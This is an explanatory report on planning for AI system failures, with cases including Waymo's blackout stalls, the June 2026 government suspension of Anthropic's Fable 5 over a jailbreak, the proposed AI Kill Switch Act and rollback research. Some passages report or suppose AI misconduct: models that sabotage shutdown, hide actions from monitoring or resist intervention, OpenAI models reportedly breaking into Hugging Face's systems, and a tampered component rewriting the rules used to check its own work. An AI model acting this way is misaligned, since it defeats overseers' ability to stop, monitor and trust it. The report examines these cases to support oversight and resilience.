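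Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. The later filing counts 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car in the rest, fewer than 64. Dividing the stops by the crossings would not give a failure rate, because some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo also notes that without reviewing each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it received.

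The effect on emergency services is less clear. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, told reporters he had heard of Waymo cars blocking emergency vehicles and had phoned the company's chief executive to ask that the cars leave the road. In the filing, Waymo attributes the suspension to street conditions and does not mention the call. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the CPUC in January of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders. In the filing three weeks later, Waymo said it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved a car themselves.

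Some experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote team. Waymo attributed the problem to a backlog of requests. Most cars could probably still reach the team, since a high share eventually drove on, though some may have had poor coverage. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, considers both possibilities and labels them speculation. Smith had seen other companies manage requests badly when they received more than their staff could handle. Poor sorting and assignment of requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

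Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the remote team answers requests in order of arrival, it may clear a car to move while the car blocking it is still waiting for a response. The team would need to see the whole jam and free the cars in the right order.

### When every car asks at once

A simple model shows how a remote team can be more than adequate on a normal day and fail in a blackout. Let N be the number of cars, Z the average time a car drives between requests and X the number of requests the team can answer per minute. When the team is fully occupied, it takes N/X minutes to answer every car once. A car spends Z of those minutes driving and waits for the rest, so the average wait R is

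R = N/X − Z

Suppose a company has 800 cars and a team that can answer 40 requests a minute. (These figures are invented, not Waymo's.) On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every 40 minutes on average, so the team receives about 20 requests a minute, half its capacity. Because the cars ask independently, the team would rarely receive more than 35 requests in a minute. The company could reasonably conclude that it had twice the staff it needed.

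In a blackout, each car meets dark signals and requests help every ten minutes. The average wait becomes 800/40 − 10, or ten minutes, so half the fleet is standing still at any moment. Data from ordinary days would not have predicted this peak, because a single event made all the cars request help more often at the same time. The company could remove most of the wait by doubling the team or by making the cars request help half as often.

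The same error can occur in an office. The benefits agency's caseworkers can keep up when the model fails on one type of claim, but not when it stops entirely. Suppose three neighbouring agencies share one reserve of 20 caseworkers to save money. This works if their systems fail on different days, but if all three use the same supplier's model, they will probably need the caseworkers on the same day.

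Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish between systems that act under supervision, which a person can interrupt, and systems that need a person's approval before they act. Waymo's cars are usually in the first group, but they moved into the second whenever they sent a query about a dark traffic signal. Requiring approval is more cautious for a single car at a single junction, but it becomes a hazard itself when hundreds of cars are waiting for approval.

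### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. By the end of January 2026, it had installed an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, which lets it respond sooner. It could also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there sent fewer requests. The company promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders, but did not list a larger remote team among its changes.

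Reducing the number of requests is a sensible remedy for blackouts, but it depends on recognising the cause. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks, and several autonomous vehicles stalled in traffic lanes. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some vehicles ran out of battery power and that some removals took three to four hours because the tow trucks were stuck in the same traffic. The fallback for cars that could not move therefore depended on the road those cars were blocking.

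California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses autonomous vehicles, was already preparing new rules when the blackout happened. It announced their adoption on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to The Robot Report, local emergency officials can now declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message. ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must also respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. The rules set training requirements for remote assistants and require companies to report immobilised vehicles. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather its cars drive in, according to Transport Topics.

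According to Digital Policy Alert, the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, three days before the fireworks. Even if a company directs its cars to leave within two minutes, they may be unable to if each one is waiting for a person to answer or for another car to move. In a letter later that month, Lurie asked the state to make companies keep disabled vehicles out of traffic lanes, share live data with cities and prove through tests that their cars can cope with large events.

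Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the blackout that regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) also quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, a measure that would address capacity directly.

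The CPUC has taken a different course. Waymo told it that the blackout raised no issues that the commission's current rulemaking should address. Commission staff approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan on 14 August 2026 (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The approval allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and to other parts of the state (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026). In September, a commissioner proposed a decision on matters such as exemptions, suspended permits and airports (California Public Utilities Commission, *Track 1A Decision*, 2026). None of its headings concerns remote assistance capacity, and it has no legal effect unless the commission votes for it.

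In November 2026, California ordered Waymo off its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to encounters with construction zones, not to the blackout. Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The order was a narrow suspension of the type described in the previous section, since it covered only freeways.

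### How people lose the skill to take over

Waymo's remote staff answered requests every day, but caseworkers who rarely decide a claim get little practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among people who supervise automated industrial plants in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate the work they understand and leave people to handle the rest, including failures of the automation. Handling those failures takes more skill than routine operation, but the operators have had little chance to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which seldom need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

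CISA's guidance also warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It suggests training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses, and notes that keeping people involved in decisions keeps them trained for emergencies. It does not specify how much practice is enough.

Medicine provides some evidence that performance can decline quickly. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools can mark suspicious growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how examinations without AI changed at four Polish clinics after they introduced such a tool in late 2021. The clinics then used the tool on some days but not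 on others.

The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the tool. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true effect could be small or large. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

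Because the study was observational, the fall may have had another cause. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they could not rule out other differences. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient. The researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they search for growths.

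In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) considers the missing times an important weakness and thinks some confounding probably remains. Zhou also doubts that the result applies directly to the United States, where the target detection rate is 35%. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

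Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to AI become less focused and less motivated without it. To rule out other changes over time, they also argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in skill within a few months. The same argument makes a rapid loss of skill through AI less plausible and a change in attention more plausible. This matters for a fallback because more training may not help a caseworker who knows the rules but has come to expect the computer to catch mistakes.

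The study cannot settle this question, and the researchers call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work under both conditions in random order. Still, the study gives an agency reason to measure its caseworkers' performance instead of assuming that experienced staff will keep their skills.

### How much skill the benefits agency can lose

At full productivity, the agency's reserve can decide 480 claims a day, and 360 urgent claims must be decided each day. It can therefore decide all the urgent claims only while productivity is at least 75% (360/480). The table shows what happens as productivity falls.

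| Productivity | Claims decided each day | Caseworkers who can be absent | Urgent claims reach their one-day limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 480 | 5 | Never |
| 90% | 432 | 3 | Never |
| 80% | 384 | 1 | Never |
| 75% | 360 | 0 | Never |
| 60% | 288 | None available to spare | 5 days |
| 50% | 240 | None available to spare | 3 days |

A reserve at 80% of its full productivity appears to pass, but a second absence makes it too small. The threshold also rises with demand. If claims rise by 10%, 396 are urgent each day, and the reserve needs 82.5% of its full productivity.

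The limits in the last two rows assume that productivity stays low, but caseworkers who return to manual work will probably speed up. Suppose they start at 50% and regain five percentage points each day. They fall behind by 120 urgent claims on the first day and by 96, 72, 48 and 24 over the next four days, then keep pace on the sixth. The backlog peaks at 360 claims, or one day's arrivals, so the reserve only just stays within the limit. If they started at 45% and recovered at the same rate, the backlog would exceed it. The agency therefore needs to know both how fast its caseworkers are on the first morning and how quickly they speed up.

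Time lost at the start counts against the same allowance. If finding passwords and printing lists takes half a day, 180 urgent claims are waiting when work begins. Even at full productivity, the caseworkers can reduce that backlog by only 120 a day, so clearing it takes a day and a half.

The fixed rule described earlier would help more here than with ordinary claims. It would approve half the urgent claims and leave 180 for the caseworkers, who could manage them at 37.5% of full productivity.

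The agency should measure its reserve caseworkers' accuracy as well as their productivity, by mixing in claims with known answers. The Polish study measured how many patients doctors found growths in, not how fast the doctors worked, so its figures cannot predict how many claims a caseworker will decide. A caseworker who is out of practice may slow down, or may keep up the pace by skipping checks. If caseworkers skipped checks, the agency would still count 480 decisions and believe that its reserve was ready.

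### Keeping caseworkers in practice

Under rotation, a few caseworkers at a time decide real claims while the model handles the rest. If one of the 20 caseworkers does this each day, each decides 24 claims every 20 working days. The agency could instead hold a manual day every 20 working days, when all 20 work together and decide 480 claims. Both methods take the same labour and give each caseworker the same amount of practice, but they expose different weaknesses.

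Rotation quickly reveals small problems, such as a changed form or an expired account, because someone uses the manual process every day. But it never puts the whole reserve to work at once. Waymo's remote team had plenty of practice answering one car after another, which did not prepare the company for the evening when all the cars needed help. A manual day would show whether 20 people can log in at the same time and whether one manager can countersign their decisions.

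A manual day need not delay anyone much. The agency can keep the model running for the other 1,920 claims. If it stops the model completely to make the exercise more realistic, the caseworkers should decide the urgent claims first, as they would in a real suspension. The 1,920 claims then wait overnight, and the model clears them in just over half of the next working day, in addition to that day's new claims.

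Practice on real claims may still not be enough. After the AI tool arrived in the Polish clinics, doctors did almost half of their examinations without it, far more manual work than one day in 20, but their detection rate in those examinations still fell. If AI caused the decline, regular manual work did not prevent it. Caseworkers may also need feedback, because one who never learns which of her decisions were wrong can repeat the same mistake on every manual day.

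Simulation can provide that feedback, because the trainer knows the right answers. The agency can give its caseworkers old claims, including rare and difficult ones, and increase the volume until they fall behind, without risk to claimants. Sharma and Pursiainen think that organisations running critical infrastructure need to invest substantially in such training. Bainbridge preferred to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, and saw simulators as the alternative where that was impractical. She also identified their main limitation, which is that trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has imagined. Training should therefore teach people how to approach unfamiliar problems as well as how to respond to familiar ones.

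The agency may already have much of the rotation it needs. As the previous section suggested, caseworkers could audit 100 decisions a day without first seeing the model's answers, and handle the urgent refusals themselves. Each of them would then work on claims more than two days in five. The agency could add a full manual day every three months, and use simulation for rare claims and for staff whose accuracy has dropped. On the first manual day, some of the 20 caseworkers will probably find that their accounts no longer work.

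## When a supplier or government withdraws the system

A deployer can also lose a system without choosing to stop it. The benefits agency's model might decide claims correctly on Friday and be unavailable on Monday because the company that runs it has closed, ended the contract or been ordered by a government to withdraw it. The agency cannot repair the model or decide when to restore it. It has to rely on its 20 caseworkers and any other fallback it has prepared, and it may not know for how long.

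### How much notice a deployer gets

The notice depends mainly on why the system is going away. The table gives typical patterns, which a particular contract or order may change.

| Cause | Usual notice | How the loss usually ends |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | None | The supplier repairs the service, often within hours |
| Retirement of a model | Weeks or months | The deployer moves to another model |
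| Contract dispute | The period in the contract, or none if the supplier alleges a serious breach | The parties settle, or the deployer changes supplier |
| Insolvency | Little or none, though an administrator may keep the service running for a while | A buyer takes over the service, or it closes |
| Sanctions | Often none, sometimes with a limited period for winding down | The government lifts the sanctions or grants a licence |
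| Government order against a model | Hours or none | The government withdraws or changes the order |

Retirement is the easiest to plan for, but it can remove a fallback as well as a main system. Claude Marketplaces' *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026), an unofficial newsletter, reports that two older Anthropic models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, were due to stop answering requests from customers' software on 15 June 2026. On 12 June, a government order had led Anthropic to disable its newest models, including Fable 5. A deployer that used Fable 5 and kept Opus 4 in reserve would have lost its main system without warning and its fallback three days later, on schedule.

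### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and was open to the public. Only a small group of organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work.

Two days later, Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, an Anthropic investor, warned the White House that people might be able to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or bypass its safeguards. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Politico's reporting, describes about 24 hours of talks in which senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government called at 1 pm on 12 June, cited a national security threat without giving details,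 and gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models.

A formal directive followed at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a government licence, including those in the United States and its own employees. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the licence requirement applied "until further notice" and that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

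The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, who could lawfully have kept using them. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Anthropic's other models remained available.

The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that this permission covered those organisations' foreign employees. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Customers who used Anthropic's own services got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Anthropic promised to restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible but gave no date.

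Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and that the classifier blocks the technique in question more than 99% of the time. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

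### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By Sacks's account, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls.

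Sacks denied that the order was connected to an earlier dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes another senior official, who blamed the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities and claimed it had damaged the government's trust.

There is a reasonable case for acting quickly on such a warning. The model was three days old, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and each extra day would have given attackers more time to look for a better bypass. A jailbreak that reveals only minor flaws can also be an early sign of a broader weakness.

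Anthropic argued that this jailbreak was too narrow to justify a recall because it had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. The company reports that in later tests, every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in the Amazon researchers' report. Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It supports a government power to block unsafe models, but only under a law with a transparent and fair process, and it complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

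If Anthropic's comparisons are accurate, they seriously weaken the claim that the reported technique made Fable 5 unusually dangerous. They don't rule out a worse, undiscovered jailbreak, and Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in the result. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

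The legal basis was also uncertain. Export controls traditionally cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but as Reddie explains, a company can keep a model inside the United States while people all over the world use it remotely. Export control specialists told Reuters that the regulations do not cover such remote access. This doubt offers deployers little protection, because a supplier facing criminal penalties will probably comply before challenging the order, cutting off access long before a court rules.

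### What the suspension disrupted

The loss of access is well documented, but its effects on particular services are not. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* quotes Ashish Tandon, head of the software security company Indusface, as claiming that hundreds of millions of people had already used the technology and "ran [it] in production". The same article cites a TechCrunch report that Indian developers and companies had only recently begun to experiment with it. The TechCrunch account is more plausible, because the model had been public for three days.

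A critic quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Losing a pilot project may set back research, but the critic did not identify a hospital or a patient whose care had suffered. The wider warnings about dependence on American suppliers are mostly predictions.

Customers could switch to another Anthropic model, such as Opus 4.8, or to another company. National Law Review (2026) published a law firm's advice on how to switch, but these accounts contain little about what customers did. The suspension is therefore good evidence that a supplier's system can become unavailable within an evening, but weak evidence of what happens when an established service stops as a result.

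The benefits agency can estimate the second for itself. Suppose its system had depended on Fable 5, with no substitute. The agency would have gone without the model for 12 working days, from Monday 15 June to Tuesday 30 June. If caseworkers had decided urgent claims first, the oldest ordinary claim would have waited 11.3 days, longer than the agency's ten-day limit, and 23,040 claims would have been undecided. The fixed rule that approves half of all claims would have cut the longest wait to about 8.5 days.

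The agency would also have had to act without knowing that the suspension would last 12 working days. Anthropic's first statement described the order as a misunderstanding and promised to restore access as soon as possible, which might have persuaded a manager to wait. If the agency needed eight working days to connect and check a substitute, it would have had to start by the middle of the third day to stay within its 10.6-day limit.

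### Finding every call to the model

The first step in preparing is to expand the agency's map of its service to list everything that uses the model. The agency knows about the program that decides claims, but it may not know that the company that scans its documents uses the same model to read payslips, or that its telephone service uses the model to summarise calls. If the model becomes unavailable, the caseworkers who take over may no longer be able to search the payslips.

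The law firm writing in National Law Review advises companies to look for indirect calls of this kind in internal tools, automated agents and suppliers' products. They should also check aliases, names that can point to different models at different times. If the agency's software requests the supplier's "latest" model, the supplier can switch it to a newly released model without anyone at the agency deciding to change. Companies should check routing rules and automatic fallbacks too, because a program may be set to try the suspended model again whenever its first choice is busy.

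The agency should keep an inventory that records, for each use, the exact model, the company that provides access to it, the data the model receives and what stops working without it. Checking invoices and network logs can turn up uses that managers have forgotten. The inventory also helps if an order bars only some people from using a model, since the agency would have to find out which of its staff and contractors could access it.

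### Why a substitute may decide differently

Many suppliers offer models through similar interfaces, so a programmer may be able to replace one with another in an afternoon by changing a name in the settings. The new model will accept the same claims and return answers in the same format, but the answers may differ.

Suppose the agency's model and a substitute each decide 2% of claims wrongly, but never the same claims. They then disagree on 4% of claims, or 96 a day. The outcomes of those claims depend on which system the agency is using, even though both are equally accurate. The substitute's errors may also fall mainly on one group, such as people with redundancy payments.

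The same instructions can also have different effects on a substitute model. Suppose the agency tells its model to refer doubtful claims to a caseworker, and the model refers 5% of claims, or 120 a day. A more cautious substitute given the same instruction might refer 30%, or 720 a day, when the caseworkers can decide only 480. The agency might also approve claims automatically when the model rates its confidence at 90 or more. If the substitute tends to be overconfident, many of the claims it rates at 90 could be wrongly approved.

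Substitutes also have different safeguards. One might decline to process an urgent claim that describes domestic violence because the description resembles content its developer blocks. The original model's safeguards can change too. When Fable 5 returned, its new classifier flagged more harmless programming requests than before, and Opus 4.8 answered the requests the classifier blocked. Anthropic notifies users when Opus 4.8 answers instead, but a program might ignore the notice and treat both models' answers alike.

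The agency therefore has to test each substitute on its own claims, with the prompts, thresholds and safeguards it would use in practice. Its error tolerance determines how accurate the substitute must be. If a substitute decided every claim during the 12 working days, the tolerance would allow 240 more wrong decisions than usual, or 20 a day, which is an error rate of about 2.8% compared with the usual 2%.

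A small test cannot show such a small difference. On 500 old claims, a model with a 2% error rate would make about 10 errors and one with a 2.8% rate about 14, and chance could easily reverse that order. On 5,000 claims, they would make about 100 and 140 errors, and chance would rarely reverse the order. But the agency needs the correct answer to each test claim, and working out 5,000 answers would occupy the whole manual reserve for more than ten days. By then, ordinary claims would have reached their limit.

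The agency can avoid this by saving the answers from its daily audits. At 100 claims a day, it would have 5,000 usable answers after 50 working days if the audits were reliable. It should add claims from small groups, because a random sample would include too few of them to reveal a fault. It should also remove details it has no right to share with a second supplier.

Even after the substitute passes, the agency has to repeat the test whenever the substitute, the benefit rules or the prompts change. For the switch itself, the law firm recommends checking whether customer commitments, data rules or sector regulations require a further review, and recording when access stopped and which model took over. If the agency later discovers mistakes, that record will show which model made them.

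### Exit plans and contract terms

DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, provides a legal model for this preparation. Article 28 requires financial firms to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. The strategies must take account of a supplier's failure, a decline in the quality of its service and the end of the contract. A firm must be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and data to another supplier or in-house. Firms must document these plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically.

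Article 30 requires the contract to provide for the return of the firm's data in an accessible format if the supplier becomes insolvent, closes or loses the contract. The contract must also state termination rights and minimum notice periods. For critical or important functions, the supplier has to continue the service during an adequate transition period while the firm moves elsewhere.

DORA does not bind a benefits agency, but the agency could write similar terms into its contract. The contract should require notice before the supplier retires a model, changes its safeguards or points an alias at another version. It should also require the supplier to tell the agency as soon as it learns of an order that may affect the service. For an AI system, the data the supplier must return should include prompts, test results, records of each decision and any examples the agency supplied to adapt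 the model. The agency may be unable to move an adapted model to another supplier, because the adaptation often works only with the original supplier's model. In that case, the agency needs to keep the examples so that it can adapt another model.

No contract could have guaranteed a transition period for foreign users of Fable 5, because continuing to serve them without a licence risked criminal penalties. An insolvent supplier may also be unable to keep even a clearly worded promise. The agency should therefore plan to leave without the supplier's help, by keeping its own current copies of the prompts and decision records and paying for capacity with a second supplier before it loses the first.

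Reserved capacity matters because other customers will be looking for a replacement at the same time. Suppose two suppliers each handle half of a market, and each can take on a fifth more work than normal. If one stops, the other can absorb only a fifth of the displaced work. The agency's substitute may therefore be tested and connected but still unable to accept 2,400 claims a day.

### Holding a model locally

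The agency could instead run a model on its own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and a customer who has downloaded them can keep using the model if the developer closes. No remote supplier can switch it off, and claims can stay on the agency's premises.

Holding the model locally doesn't remove every dependency. A government could still forbid the agency from using it. The agency would also have to buy suitable machines, install security updates and employ people who can repair the system at short notice. A local model may be less accurate than the best hosted one, though it only has to be accurate enough for the cases it would decide.

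The expense is easiest to justify when a service can be interrupted only briefly and people cannot take over, as with the payment company's fraud filter. For the benefits agency, a small local model that approves only straightforward claims might be enough. The agency should compare this model with the fixed rule described earlier, which its staff can inspect line by line.

### Proposals for ordered shutdown

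Since the June order, which used a law written for exports, members of the US Congress have proposed a power designed for AI. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported on 23 July that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

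According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would cover a system if the computing power used to develop it cost more than $100 million at market prices and the company offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Companies would have to keep the ability to block users, reduce a model's computing power, disable individual functions or shut the model down completely.

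The government could intervene if, for example, a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction or hid its actions from monitoring. It could also intervene if an AI system's unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might restrict one function before suspending the whole model. The company would carry out the order itself. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

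These triggers mostly concern AI systems that escape their operators' control, whereas the June order concerned people misusing a model that did what they asked. The bill might therefore not have covered the Fable 5 case. Unless Congress also limited export controls, a government could presumably still use them in the next such case.

A second US bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, also addresses ordered shutdown, as do a 2026 California executive order and an amendment that the UK government rejected. The amendment has no legal force, and both bills would have to pass Congress. A state executive order mainly directs the state's own departments, so it would affect a private deployer elsewhere only indirectly.

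Lieu argues that companies have no legal duty to keep a means of shutting down their own systems, even as those systems begin to carry out financial transactions or control transport. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) quotes Lieu's warning that powerful systems may "even resist human intervention". Someone has to be able to shut such a system down, and a company that loses money every hour its model is off may hesitate to do so. The events of June are another argument for a dedicated law, because without one, officials used a power that specialists doubted they had, and customers had no procedure they could use to predict what would happen next.

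Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that such a law would probably not stop a cyberattack in time. That is plausible for an attack that lasts minutes, but the Hugging Face attack lasted about two days. Thierer also expects companies to treat the government's minimum as sufficient instead of competing to be safer. That objection applies to many safety rules, and it doesn't show that companies would build better shutdown mechanisms without the law.

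### Protecting services during a shutdown

The more serious objection for deployers is that one order could stop thousands of services on the same day. A hospital, a bank and the benefits agency may all use the same model, and all three would need replacements at once.

The Kill Switch bill partly addresses this objection. It could require developers to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version, and it would require them to notify affected users where possible. But an earlier version may make different decisions, and users might receive the notice after the model has stopped. A stronger law could require developers to keep a named earlier version running for essential services, so that deployers could test it in advance.

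A notice period would help the agency more than any other change. If the agency had already connected and tested a substitute, it might need only a day's notice. But attackers would have the same day to exploit the weakness. Officials could reduce this risk by cutting off anonymous and newly registered users immediately and giving verified organisations longer, but suppliers would need to know in advance who those organisations are. Anthropic could not separate its customers by nationality in June, but by 26 June the government had produced a list of organisations it trusted with Mythos 5. If such a list had been ready before the order, some of those organisations might never have lost access.

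Exempting essential services makes sense when the danger comes from outsiders misusing a model. The benefits agency's claims program can't help a foreign intelligence service find software flaws, so leaving it connected would add little risk. But if the model has begun to deceive its operators or resist instructions, an exemption would leave it running in hospitals and benefits offices, where it could do the most harm. Those services therefore need a fallback, either a different model or people, even if an exemption is available.

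An order should also have an end date. The licence requirement in June applied until further notice, so deployers could not tell whether to wait or begin an expensive move. If an order lapsed after five working days unless officials renewed it with reasons, the benefits agency could send urgent claims to its caseworkers in the first week while it started preparing its substitute. If officials renewed the order on the fifth day, the agency would still have 5.6 working days before ordinary claims reached their limit.

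## Restoring the system and repairing its decisions

Restoring an AI system involves three jobs. Engineers have to get the software running again, someone with authority has to judge whether the system may decide cases again, and staff have to find and correct the wrong decisions it made before it stopped. The benefits agency might finish the engineering in an hour and still need weeks to correct the decisions.

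### Choosing what to restore

Engineers usually repair a failed system by restoring a saved version that worked. *Statement 36*, part of the Australian government's guidance to its agencies on AI, recommends this approach. Agencies should plan each rollout and rollback to limit data corruption, shift work between old and new versions in a controlled way, and check that a system is healthy before sending it work. After a predefined critical failure, the system should revert automatically to the "last stable version". For any other failure, people should analyse the problem and decide what to do.

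The guidance doesn't define "stable". Engineers often call a version stable if it runs without crashing, but the benefits agency's model didn't crash on any of the five days when it wrongly refused people. If the agency saves a copy every night, its newest copies contain the fault. The agency should therefore store audit results with each version, and count a version as stable only if those results were good.

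Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, tested how recovery methods choose which saved version to restore. In their tests, one version of a document or table passed its checks, the program then saved a newer version that it was not allowed to build on, and a failure interrupted the work. A method that restored the newest version chose the disallowed one in all four scripted tests and all 20 tests with real files, while a method that restored the newest approved version chose correctly every time. A later repair still made the final result acceptable in every test, so checking only that result would have missed all 24 wrong choices.

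The agency also has to restore parts that work together. If its engineers return to last year's model but keep this year's prompt, the combination may fail even though each part worked in its original setting. The prompt might, for example, refer to a question that last year's claim form didn't include. Confidence thresholds may not carry over to the older model either, just as they may not carry over to a substitute model. Knight Capital's engineers made a similar mistake when they reinstalled old code while orders still carried a setting meant for the new code. Zhang and Liu warn that rolling back one item alone can break its links to others, though they did not test this.

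The agency should restore the model, prompts, thresholds and reference data as a set, but review the permissions separately and leave the case records alone except to add corrections. Restoring old permissions could reactivate a password that staff cancelled during the suspension. Restoring the whole case database to its state before the fault would erase every claim that has arrived since, along with the decisions caseworkers made by hand. Zhang and Liu's scripted system similarly kept its log of past actions outside the part it restored, so a rollback could not erase it.

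### When a system should not resume

A sound saved state is not always enough to justify resuming. Zhang and Liu treat each resumption as a pair (b, r), where b is the saved state and r is the next action. The system may continue only if current evidence supports b and the rules allow r from b. If no pair meets both conditions, the system must stop and, where the rules require it, ask for help.

They tested this rule in 36 runs. In 12, the system had to resume. In another 12, the evidence for every saved state had expired. In the last 12, a saved state was sound, but an earlier action might already have taken effect outside the system, so no continuing action was allowed. The system decided correctly every time. The runs that required it to resume were a useful control, because without them a system that always refused would have had a perfect score.

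The benefits agency could face the same uncertainty with payments. If the connection fails just after the system sends a batch to the bank, a restarted system might send the batch again and pay everyone twice. Before the system continues, somebody has to ask the bank what it received.

Zhang and Liu also tested a tampered component that changed the rules on permitted actions and then supplied the altered rules for checking its own work, so the work passed. When the researchers kept a separate copy of the rules that the component could not reach, the work failed the check, but too late to prevent the action. This is a reason for the agency to keep its restart criteria where the team that wants to restart the system cannot edit them.

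These were small, constructed tests with rules that the researchers supplied. Separate programs restored the files and made the permission decisions, and nobody ran them together in a working service. The results are evidence that software can follow restart rules, but they don't help decide what the rules for a benefits model should be.

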